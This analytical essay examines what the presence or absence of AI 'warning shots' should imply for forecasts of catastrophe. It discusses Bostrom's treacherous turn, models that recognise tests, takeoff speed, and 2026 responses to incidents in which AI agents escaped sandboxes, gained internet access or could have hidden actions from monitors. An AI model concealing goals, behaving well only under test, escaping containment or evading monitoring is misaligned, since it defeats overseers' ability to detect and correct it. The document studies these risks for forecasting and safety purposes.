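Andrews and Sarkar's measure can be used before the outcome is known, which makes it attractive for extinction forecasts, where nobody can wait for the result. They also applied it to forecasts of stock returns up to ten years ahead. But consistency does not guarantee accuracy. A forecaster who puts extinction at 21% with or without a warning shot will pass all of these checks, even if they have never considered what a warning shot would mean.

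## What the absence of warning shots shows

Forecasters whose answers are consistent have an estimate for a future without a warning shot, but consistency alone does not determine whether it should be higher or lower than their overall estimate. If people use increasingly capable AI systems for years and nothing goes badly wrong, one explanation is that the systems are probably safe. Another is that a capable system has goals its developers would not approve of and is behaving well until it can get away with behaving badly.

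Bostrom made the second reading famous in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines a future where self-driving vehicles and military drones sometimes kill people by mistake, but these accidents become rarer as the systems get smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then develop a much more general system, which behaves better and better in a sandbox as they make it more intelligent. When they let it out, it turns on them. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn".

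The system need not have been plotting all along. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money, so everyone is pleased with it. Later it becomes capable enough to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Until the AI thinks of this, there is no hidden plan to discover.

Luke Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, quotes Bostrom, who distrusts sandbox tests because friendly and unfriendly AIs both have reason to behave nicely in them. In terms of Bayes' rule, this makes the likelihood ratio close to 1, so good behaviour would be almost no evidence either way. The absence of warning shots is alarming only if it is more likely in futures that end in catastrophe than in other futures.

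### When silence should raise the estimate

Bayes' rule gives the exact condition:

P(U|not-W) / P(U) = P(not-W|U) / P(not-W)

The absence of warning shots raises the estimate only if P(W|U) is lower than P(W), meaning that warning shots are less likely in futures that end in catastrophe than in futures overall.

The absence of warning shots can lower the estimated probability of catastrophe even if most catastrophes come without warning. Suppose that only 30% of catastrophes follow a warning shot, and that 20% of all futures contain one. The chance of seeing no warning shot is then 70% in futures that end in catastrophe and 80% overall, so seeing none should lower the estimate by an eighth.

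Because expected changes cancel out, anyone who would find silence alarming has to find a warning shot reassuring, even if nobody responds to it.

### Three kinds of world

The earlier examples divided worlds into those where alignment is hard and those where it is easy. To represent the treacherous turn, a forecaster can divide the dangerous worlds again, into "clumsy" worlds, where misaligned systems misbehave before they are capable enough to succeed, and "concealed" worlds, where they mostly behave well until they can succeed. Suppose nobody responds to warning shots, so they have no effect on the risk. The last two columns show what happens in 1,000 possible futures.

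| Kind of world | Prior probability | Chance of a warning shot | Chance of extinction | Futures with no warning shot | Extinctions among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 20% | 2% | 480 | 10 |
| Clumsy | 25% | 80% | 30% | 50 | 15 |
| Concealed | 15% | 10% | 60% | 135 | 81 |
| All | 100% | 33.5% | 17.7% | 665 | 106 |

If no warning shot happens, the estimated probability of extinction falls from 17.7% to 15.9% (106 of the 665 futures without one). The absence of warning shots would raise the estimate only if they were less common in futures that end in extinction than in all futures. They are more common, occurring in about 40% of futures that end in extinction and 33.5% of all futures.

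The absence of warning shots lowers the total risk slightly but raises concealed worlds' share of it from about half to about three quarters. A government that had been preparing for visible accidents should therefore move some of its effort to finding systems that hide their goals.

Another forecaster might also put 60% on safe worlds, but only 5% on clumsy worlds and 35% on concealed ones. The absence of warning shots would raise this forecaster's estimate of catastrophe from 23.7% to 25.0%, while a warning shot would lower it to 18.2%, because it would suggest that the AI systems are not good at hiding. With these rates, the absence of warning shots raises the estimate once the prior on concealed worlds exceeds about 24%, or three fifths of the dangerous worlds.

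This result depends on warning shots being less likely in concealed worlds (10%) than in safe ones (20%). That could be true if a system that is waiting to act also prevents accidents that might lead people to inspect it. But a concealed world would probably also contain many ordinary AI systems, which would cause ordinary accidents. If the chance of a warning shot were 20% in both kinds of world, the absence of warning shots would lower the second forecaster's estimate from 23.7% to 23.5%.

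If the rates are equal, a warning shot is evidence only that the world is clumsy, and clumsy worlds have a 30% chance of extinction. A warning shot would therefore raise overall estimates that are below 30% and lower those above it. The absence of warning shots would have the opposite effect, so it would increase concern only among people whose estimates were already above 30%.

The estimate also depends on how people respond to a warning shot. If their response cut the subsequent risk by 30%, the first forecaster would start at 15.6%, and the absence of warning shots would raise the estimate to 15.9%. That absence would be no stronger a sign of danger than before, but it would mean that no warning shot had prompted people to take precautions.

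### Does the argument prove too much?

If an AI's good behaviour is not evidence that it is safe, it is unclear what could be. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher compares Bostrom's argument with a defence of belief in God. Critics of religion argue that a good God would not allow pointless suffering. Sceptical theists reply that seemingly pointless suffering may serve a purpose humans cannot understand. Bostrom similarly denies that people can infer that an AI is safe because it seems safe.

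Danaher sees two ways to take this. One is to treat it as reducing Bostrom's argument to absurdity. An AI that can hide its goals can also hide its intelligence, for example by failing hard tests on purpose, so Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing system Watson might already have been superintelligent and waiting for its chance. People rightly ignore the philosopher David Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, and perhaps they should ignore this possibility too. The other is to accept the argument and be even more worried than Bostrom, to the point of shutting down all AI research.

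The three-world model suggests a less extreme conclusion. The absence of warning shots is good evidence against clumsy worlds, but it cannot distinguish safe worlds from concealed ones if warning shots are equally likely in both. A long enough absence would then rule out the clumsy worlds and leave the first forecaster with 80% on safe worlds and 20% on concealed ones. The estimate of extinction would fall towards 13.6%, and more tests would not lower it further if a concealed system would pass them as easily as a safe one.

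With the original rates, a long silence implies a higher risk of catastrophe than a short one. A second quiet period of the same length would raise the estimate from 15.9% to 16.2%, and a third would raise it to 17.3%. By then the forecaster has almost ruled out the clumsy worlds and is mostly comparing safe worlds with concealed ones, and silence is slightly more likely in the concealed worlds.

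The model also helps explain Danaher's example of Watson. The absence of warning shots barely reduces the probability of a concealed world, but it doesn't make that probability large. Nobody had a good reason to think that a quiz-playing system could plan a takeover, so the probability started tiny and stayed tiny. A forecaster who puts 15% or 35% on concealed worlds needs some other reason to do so.

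### What forecasters expected to learn from silence

Most of the concerned participants in the 2023 study would have found the absence of warning signs somewhat reassuring. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe was 25% overall and about 23% if no such group found this by 2030. The researchers explain the lower estimate by noting that several years of progress would have passed without these abilities becoming apparent. For a single AI-caused disaster by 2030, with over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days, the group's median was 32% if it happened and 22% if it did not.

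These changes are small partly because the participants already thought a warning shot was unlikely, and the absence of an unlikely event usually lowers an estimate only slightly. The concerned group gave the single disaster a 17% chance. If a warning shot with that probability would raise someone's estimate by 10 percentage points, its absence should lower the estimate by about 2. If the warning shot were 54% likely and would raise the estimate by the same amount, its absence should lower it by almost 12.

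The absence of warning shots could still reduce the disagreement between the groups. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant whose estimate is 22.9% and a sceptic whose estimate is 0.2%. If evaluators did not find the dangerous abilities, the worried participant's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the sceptic's would hardly change, so the gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 19.2. If evaluators did find them, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the worried participant's estimate would rise much more than the sceptic's.

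Two of the 11 concerned participants would have reacted the other way. One, given the pseudonym Ume in the study, put the probability of catastrophe at 60% overall but at only 3% if evaluators found the abilities, which Ume thought 6% likely. This implies an estimate of about 64% if evaluators did not find them. The other participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 17% after a finding they considered 40% likely, which implies about 30% without one.

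Ume's reasoning is close to Bostrom's. A misaligned system would reveal these abilities only if it had them, could not take over, and was foolish enough to show them anyway. Ume thought this combination unlikely, so a system that openly demonstrated the abilities would probably be an aligned one doing what its testers asked. Ume would therefore have been greatly relieved by a finding that alarmed most of the other participants.

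In the later study by McCaslin and colleagues, five experts answered a question about attempts to shut down a power-seeking system. They expected to learn more from the absence of a warning shot than the 2023 group did, at least over a longer period. Their average multiplier for no shutdown attempt by 2050 was 0.6, which would lower the experts' estimate of extinction from about 17% to 10%. They had given an attempt a 54% chance, so its absence would surprise them more than the absence of a disaster would have surprised the 2023 group.

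The absence of a shutdown attempt could also have several explanations. Perhaps no system seeks power, or one does and nobody tries to stop it, or AI progress stalls and no system is capable enough to be worth shutting down. McCaslin and colleagues suspected that respondents had inferred stalled AI progress when answering another question. The superforecasters would on average lower their estimate of extinction by a fifth if there were still no aligned AGI in 2070, perhaps because they took this to mean there would probably be no AGI at all. The experts would raise theirs by half.

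Long deadlines create another problem, because "no warning shot by 2050" includes futures in which AI kills everyone in 2040 without warning, and nobody in those futures would be alive in 2050 to observe that there had been no warning shot. In the three-world model, suppose that 20 of the 106 extinctions without a warning shot happen before the deadline. The conditional estimate is still 15.9%, but someone who reaches the deadline without seeing a warning shot should put the remaining risk at about 13% (86 out of 645).

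### How hard people look

A lack of known warning shots means only that nobody has noticed a serious failure. If people would notice only half of the warning shots in each kind of world, noticing none would lower the first forecaster's estimate from 17.7% to 17.0%, instead of 15.9%. If nobody were looking, the estimate would not fall.

Some of the 2023 participants disagreed about how hard evaluators would look for the dangerous abilities. Ume doubted that anyone would think it wise to test for them in a sufficiently open environment. If so, a lack of findings could just mean that evaluators were being careful. Some sceptics suspected that safety organisations had an incentive to conclude that a model had met the criteria. If they were right, a report that no model had done so would be especially reassuring.

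What people look for matters even more. If better monitoring raised the chance of a warning shot in clumsy worlds from 80% to 95%, and no warning shot occurred, the first forecaster's estimate would fall to 15.0%, only slightly below the original 15.9%. If researchers could instead expose half of the concealed systems, and this counted as a warning shot, the absence of one would lower the estimate to 11.5%. Even careful monitoring for accidents does little to address the worry behind the treacherous turn.

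How much the absence of warning shots shows also depends on what AI systems can do. A weak system cannot cause a serious failure whatever its goals, so its good record is almost no evidence about more capable systems. A very capable system might be able to hide what it is doing. The absence of warning shots is therefore most informative when systems are capable enough to do harm but not to conceal it. Bostrom thought there might be a brief moment, which he called the "conception of deception", when an AI has realised that it should deceive people but has not yet hidden the realisation. Danaher points out that nobody had been watching for it, and it is unclear what it would look like.

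The incidents of 2026 were small failures, and there have still been no known failures that killed people. The incidents suggest that companies can miss failures for a while, since OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face breach even though its agents did little to look harmless.

### Models that recognise tests

Much of the evidence that AI systems are safe comes from tests, and many models can tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites 2025 work showing that leading models distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. It also reports that models that mention being tested often behave more safely, and that what a model has learned about tests may make it behave more safely even when it does not mention them.

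*SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models that control robots, found that all three open-weight models it examined acted unsafely less often when their reasoning suggested that they suspected a test. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning suggested this suspicion, compared with 39% otherwise. If the same is true of other models, tests will understate how often robots act unsafely in real use.

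The size of the distortion is uncertain. If a model like this suspected a test in a fifth of its tasks, it would act unsafely in 36% of all its tasks, not far below 39%. The more obviously hazardous tasks may also look most like tests, in which case suspicion would not cause the safer behaviour. *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes, and describes a model that suspected a test, thought that refusing might be right, and poured the liquid anyway. Other work from 2026 found that adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had little or no effect on its answers.

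However, counting such remarks may miss many cases, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of the transcripts from one alignment evaluation. The paper also discusses OpenAI's attempt to train models not to scheme (pursue hidden goals). The training reduced covert behaviour in tests but made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests. If developers train away the visible signs of misbehaviour in this way, a clumsy world could become a concealed one while its test results improve.

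Because a model may behave better when it suspects a test, tests without incidents are weaker evidence of safety than years of real use without incidents. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test should start to cause trouble soon after its release, and people would have a chance to notice. Only a system that also waits for a good opportunity would cause no trouble in either setting. Better behavior in tests doesn't show that a model has hidden goals, though, since it may simply have learned what testers want.

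## Takeoff speed and the chance of a warning shot

Years of real use without incidents can reassure people only if takeoff is slow enough to allow those years. A fast takeoff might leave only weeks or months between the first AI systems that can do serious harm and the first that can cause a catastrophe, so there might be no warning shot simply because there was no time for one. A forecaster's view of takeoff speed therefore affects both how likely they think a warning shot is and what they should conclude from one.

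### Why slow takeoffs should bring more warning shots

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that takeoff will probably be slow because it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expected someone to build a slightly worse version of AGI before the real one, and expected that version to transform the world already. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so even this slow takeoff would be extremely fast. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of a later debate, he still saw about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff.

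In a slow takeoff, AI systems spend longer at a level where they can do a lot of damage but people can still stop them. Companies also have time to deploy more of them, so there are more chances for one to fail.

Suppose that while AI is at this intermediate level, there is a 26% chance each year of a failure serious enough to count as a warning shot. If the period lasts four years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.74⁴, or 70%. If it lasts nine months, the same annual risk gives a chance of 1 − 0.74^0.75, or 20%.

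The yearly chance of a warning shot might differ between fast and slow takeoffs. Developers in a fast takeoff may be more careless, and their systems may do more each month. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring takeoff by how much useful alignment work people can do during it, instead of by calendar time. If AI tools made every researcher 100 times as effective, they could do as much work in nine months as they would in 75 years at today's pace. But public failures also depend on how quickly customers start using AI, and customers are unlikely to adopt it 100 times as fast.

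Extra systems also add fewer chances of a warning shot if they are all alike. *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* considers a future in which whether the first advanced AI is aligned is a good guide to whether later ones are. A million copies of one model will meet more unusual situations than a single copy, but they are not a million independent tests of whether developers can align AI.

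### Why a slow takeoff might still come without warning

Under that post, one commenter agreed that a sudden jump in AI's abilities would mean fewer warning shots. Another pointed out that gradual progress doesn't guarantee any. A ship's captain may get no warning of a mutiny, even if the crew's anger has built up slowly, because sensible mutineers keep quiet until they are strong enough to win. Similarly, an AI needs to be able to take over, to deceive people, and to judge whether a takeover would work. All three abilities could improve gradually, but if the AI can deceive people and judge its chances before it can take over, it won't try until it is likely to succeed.

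The first commenter accepted that there might be no failed takeover before a successful one, but still expected smaller deceptions to be discovered, as they are among people. On this view, the mutiny argument rules out only one kind of warning shot, the failed takeover.

Yudkowsky, Christiano's opponent in the debate, also thought that gradual progress could look sudden. Suppose an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months. If it expects to need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, its best plan is to pretend to be less capable for a year. Regulators could also keep the public from seeing weaker systems. Yudkowsky thinks the world could end before self-driving cars go on general sale, because the cars need government approval. If he is right, there could be several years of intermediate AI with very few public failures.

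A sudden jump in strategic ability could also come from one developer's lead over the others. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used historical cases to argue that even a gradual takeoff could let one group dominate the rest. He later pointed out that European empires ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850. A commenter replied that the signs were visible earlier in the leading countries. Britain's population, for example, grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was already fast by historical standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Even so, someone watching only the world economy would have noticed the change too late.

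Gradual progress can also make failures seem normal. If AI accidents get slightly worse each year, people may get used to each one before the next happens, and developers may keep taking small steps without considering the total risk. Under Kokotajlo's definition, which requires an event to change people's minds, this would make warning shots rarer. Under a definition based on a damage threshold, the accidents would still count as warning shots, but people would do less about them.

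### Would people use the extra time?

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna compared a slow takeoff with the COVID-19 pandemic. A slow takeoff should let people learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a serious problem. She argued that the pandemic offered the same three opportunities and that most institutions wasted them.

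Governments had learned from SARS, but those lessons did not apply well to COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand testing while the virus was spreading in China, and most did neither. In March 2020, people were still dismissing it as "just like the flu". Krakovna concluded that unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one.

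Shah, who covered her post in the Alignment Newsletter, thought the comparison was too pessimistic. Most institutions took about two months to act, which was too slow for a virus but would be quick enough in a takeoff lasting years. He also expected the causes of misalignment to stay much the same as AI becomes more powerful, so lessons from weak systems should transfer better than the lessons of SARS did. He conceded that governments had also failed at parts of the pandemic response they already understood. A later comment under Krakovna's post added that countries generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, which gives some hope that institutions improve with practice.

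Krakovna's argument is about how much difference a warning shot makes once it has happened. Even if she is right, warning shots could still be much more common in slow takeoffs.

### How takeoff speed can reverse the sign

A warning shot can lower a forecaster's estimate of catastrophe even if it would raise the estimate at every takeoff speed. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that takeoff is slow and a 40% chance that it is fast. As in the earlier calculation, the chance of a warning shot is 70% in a slow takeoff and 20% in a fast one. In a slow takeoff, the chance of extinction is 12% with a warning shot and 10% without. In a fast one, it is 42% with a warning shot and 40% without. Out of 1,000 possible futures, the forecaster expects:

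| | Warning shot | No warning shot |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 420 futures, 50 extinctions | 180 futures, 18 extinctions |
| Fast takeoff | 80 futures, 34 extinctions | 320 futures, 128 extinctions |
| Total | 500 futures, 84 extinctions | 500 futures, 146 extinctions |
| Chance of extinction | 16.8% | 29.2% |

The overall estimate of catastrophe risk is 23%. Seeing a warning shot would lower it to 16.8%, even though at either takeoff speed the risk is two percentage points higher with a warning shot than without one. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because takeoff is slow in 84% of the futures with a warning shot but only 36% of those without one, so a warning shot is evidence of a slow takeoff, which is less risky.

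A fast takeoff adds 30 percentage points of risk, and it is 48 points less likely with a warning shot than without one. Through takeoff speed alone, seeing a warning shot therefore lowers the risk estimate by 14.4 points (0.48 × 30). People who saw one should be more worried than people who did not only if the warning shot adds more than 14.4 points of risk at each speed.

Causing a warning shot would not slow takeoff. If takeoff speed were the only common cause of warning shots and catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe would be 24% after someone caused a warning shot and 22% after someone prevented one. Alignment difficulty is probably another common cause.

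The reversal also disappears if the forecaster already knows how fast takeoff is. Someone who was sure that it was slow would start at 11.4% and go up to 12% after a warning shot. But with the other numbers unchanged, people should be less worried after a warning shot than without one unless they are at least 97% confident that takeoff is slow or 98% confident that it is fast.

The example assumes that slow takeoffs are much safer. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* considers them more likely to end well overall, though not in every respect. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a stronger case for slow takeoffs. The opposing argument is that in a slow takeoff, safe AI systems would have to compete with unsafe ones whose developers had cut corners, while in a fast takeoff a single safe system might keep unsafe ones from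 ever appearing. If the two rows of risks were swapped, making slow takeoffs the dangerous ones, the estimate would be 37.2% after a warning shot and 20.8% without one.

The example also assumes that slow takeoffs produce many more warning shots than fast ones. If AI systems hid their goals so well, or people got so used to accidents, that the chance of a warning shot was only 20% at either speed, seeing one would not be evidence about takeoff speed. The estimated chance of catastrophe would then be 24% with a warning shot and 22% without one.

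### Defining takeoff by a measurable interval

Two forecasters who expect a "slow takeoff" may mean different things. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people will predictably take the phrase to mean powerful AI is a long way off. But a slow takeoff could start next year and last a decade, while a fast one could start in 2060 and last a week.

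This confusion could distort a survey on warning shots. Suppose the question is whether one will happen by 2030. A forecaster who expects a slow takeoff to start in 2035 might give a low probability of a warning shot under a slow takeoff, even if they expect several after takeoff starts. It would be better to ask whether a warning shot will happen before takeoff is over.

The survey also needs a clear start and end for takeoff. Christiano's measure uses published economic statistics, but AI could pass a point of no return before it has much effect on them. Kokotajlo imagines an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It would be too expensive to transform the economy quickly but might be able to persuade a government to ignore the people warning about it. If the economy later doubled in four years before it doubled in one, the takeoff would count as slow by Christiano's measure, even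 though people had already lost control.

Kokotajlo suggested judging how slow a takeoff is by the features that matter, including whether it has smaller failures that people can learn from. This may make sense for describing scenarios, but it would make a survey on warning shots circular, because slow takeoffs would have more of them by definition.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures how sudden an advance is by how many years it would have taken at the previous rate of progress. If AI improves as much in one month as it previously did in ten years, that counts as a ten-year jump. This is useful for describing how smooth progress is, but AI could improve perfectly smoothly and still go from harmless to catastrophic within months.

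A survey could measure takeoff speed more directly as the time it takes to go from AI that can do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, the researcher Tom Davidson predicted that this will take about three years. The survey could call a takeoff slow if it lasts at least three years and fast if it is shorter. Because this cut-off is close to Davidson's forecast, people who roughly agree with him would give both answers a substantial probability.

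Everyone might die before AI can do every job. If the survey ended the takeoff interval at extinction, a gradual takeoff that killed everyone after two years would count as fast, and fast takeoffs would look more dangerous than they are. Ending the interval when AI can do half of all jobs would leave fewer such cases. The survey should also tell respondents to assume a takeoff happens, or include a separate category for futures without one.

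### Asking for all four cases

Once the interviewer has defined takeoff and a warning shot, a forecaster needs to answer seven questions:

- How likely is a slow takeoff?
- How likely is a warning shot if takeoff is slow, and how likely if it is fast?
- How likely is extinction in each of the four cases: slow with a warning shot, slow without one, fast with one, and fast without one?

These seven answers determine every other probability involving the three events, so the interviewer can calculate the two conditional estimates and show them to the forecaster. Someone who gave the answers in the reversal example might be surprised that, by their own estimates, a warning shot should reassure them. They could accept this conclusion or decide that they had underestimated the chance of a warning shot in a fast takeoff.

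The answers also show why two people disagree. One may find a warning shot reassuring because it suggests a slow takeoff, while the other expects governments to respond well to it. They could give the same extinction estimate after a warning shot, but the first person's estimates would vary mainly with takeoff speed, and the second person's mainly with whether a warning shot occurs.

Answering seven questions takes longer than answering two, and the answers for unlikely cases will be rough. Few people have thought much about a fast takeoff with a warning shot. But in the example, that case has a probability of 8% and accounts for 40% of the extinction risk after a warning shot, so leaving it out would be a serious mistake.

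### Why one correlation is not enough

A researcher might prefer to ask how strongly slow takeoff and warning shots go together, and summarise the answer as a correlation. For two yes-or-no events, the usual coefficient is:

φ = (P(slow and W) − P(slow) × P(W)) / √(P(slow) × P(fast) × P(W) × P(not-W))

The correlation between a slow takeoff and a warning shot is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. In the reversal example, it is (0.42 − 0.30) / √(0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.49. But very different views can give the same correlation. The table keeps the example's 60% chance of a slow takeoff and its four extinction estimates, and changes only the chances of a warning shot.

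| Chance of a warning shot if slow | If fast | Correlation | Extinction after a warning shot | Extinction without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 0.49 | 16.8% | 29.2% |
| 44% | 0% | 0.49 | 12.0% | 26.3% |
| 100% | 66% | 0.49 | 21.2% | 40.0% |

In the second row, a warning shot proves that takeoff is slow, while its absence is only weak evidence that takeoff is fast. In the third row, the absence of a warning shot proves that takeoff is fast. If no warning shot occurs, a forecaster whose view matches the third row should be much more alarmed than one whose view matches the second, but the correlation doesn't reflect this difference.

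The correlation also does not measure extinction risk. If the risk were 22% with a warning shot and 20% without one at both speeds, the correlation between slow takeoff and warning shots would still be 0.49. A warning shot would then raise the forecaster's estimate of the risk, because learning about takeoff speed would no longer affect that estimate.

### Published judgements

No published expert survey appears to have measured how strongly forecasters link takeoff speed with warning shots, or to have collected estimates of the chance of catastrophe in all four cases. Existing forecasts cover only parts of the table.

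The most detailed numbers come from the commenter who expected small deceptions to come to light. They assumed that AI progresses without sudden jumps, that AI systems capable of deliberately doing each level of damage are already doing a significant amount of work, and that developers have not yet solved the problem in practice. Their estimates were:

- 95% for minor damage, such as an assistant that lies about being unable to use a scheduling tool
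- 90% for something comparable to a crime, such as an AI that embezzles from the company it runs
- 60% for a major incident, such as an AI that blows up a building after hiding its plan from everyone
- 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world

These estimates cover only gradual progress, and there is no matching set for sudden progress. They also show how much the slow row depends on the definition of a warning shot. The 70% in the reversal example falls between the commenter's figures for a crime and for a major incident.

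The commenter also said that a warning shot would be somewhat less likely in futures that end in existential catastrophe, because catastrophe is more likely without warning shots. If so, seeing a warning shot should lower the estimate of catastrophe, as in the reversal example. The commenter did not say by how much, or whether the reason was takeoff speed or people's response to warning shots.

The forecaster who multiplied four probabilities leaned towards a fairly fast takeoff but still put 75% on at least one warning shot, and expected people to have less time to react to it. If the chance of a warning shot were 75% in a fast takeoff and 90% in a slow one, the overall estimate in the example would be 23.7%, and a warning shot would lower it only to 22.7%.

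Detailed scenarios of how AI might develop can't replace these estimates. A scenario with a slow takeoff and a warning shot shows that its authors consider the combination plausible, but not how likely they think a warning shot would be if takeoff were fast.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has come closest to estimating how the risk varies with takeoff speed. Its median estimates were 2% after slow progress up to 2030 and 10% after rapid progress. Progress up to 2030 differs from takeoff speed, since AI could improve slowly until 2030 and then take off within months. But the institute could ask the same experts how likely a warning shot is in each case, and then split each estimate by whether one happens.

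## How institutions have responded to AI incidents

A slow takeoff gives people time to respond to a warning shot, but this helps only if they respond well. In the earlier examples, a warning shot that is twice as likely if alignment is hard should reassure a forecaster only if the response cuts the risk of catastrophe by at least about 46%. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the incidents around it are the first real test of how companies and governments respond. By December they had taken many steps, some within days, but few were legally binding, and some might have happened anyway because AI systems were becoming more capable.

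### Pauses in training at OpenAI

OpenAI first paused some of its own work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also paused work in its research clusters in which its leading models could run code or use tools with internet access, and restarted tasks only after assessing them.

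The breach was one of two reasons for this. The other was OpenAI's conclusion on 7 August that its upcoming Astra model might have critical cyber abilities, a threshold in the company's safety framework. Some of the measures can be traced to just one of these reasons. The halt on code and internet tools was a response to the breach. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use because of the model's possible abilities, and would probably have done so without the breach.

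A second pause, in September, was more clearly a response to an incident. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company already knew roughly how capable its models were, so the incident was probably the main cause. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training.

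Both pauses were voluntary, so OpenAI could end them when it chose. The new safeguards may last longer. Staff are expected to halt a model's activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. But the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, so a company competing with others has an ongoing reason to cut it back.

Better containment and monitoring plausibly lower the risk of catastrophe somewhat by making it harder for a misaligned system to do harm, but they do not make the system better aligned. They can also have gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October the safety groups METR and Redwood Research said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their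 actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise on 12 September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links his promise to the alarm over the Hugging Face breach, though competition with Anthropic evidently mattered too.

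Before the July breach, outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the breach, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that testing a model alone won't reveal many risks, because they depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo Research is an interested party, since it does the kind of evaluation the paper recommends.

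By 15 October Anthropic had begun to keep its pledge by giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its findings, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is less obviously independent. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

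OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second assessment covers monitoring | Sets its own priorities within that run |
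| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish |

Critics thought this fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI had also fired three safety employees, who said they feared it was retreating from its promise. The company replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

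The rules on publication matter as much as access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or there is independent evidence for it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers would at least know where the gaps are.

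Outside evaluation of AI models began before these incidents. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and METR had spent the past year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. The incidents seem to have given evaluators deeper access, and sooner. Whether that reduces the risk depends on how developers respond to what evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

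### The White House accord

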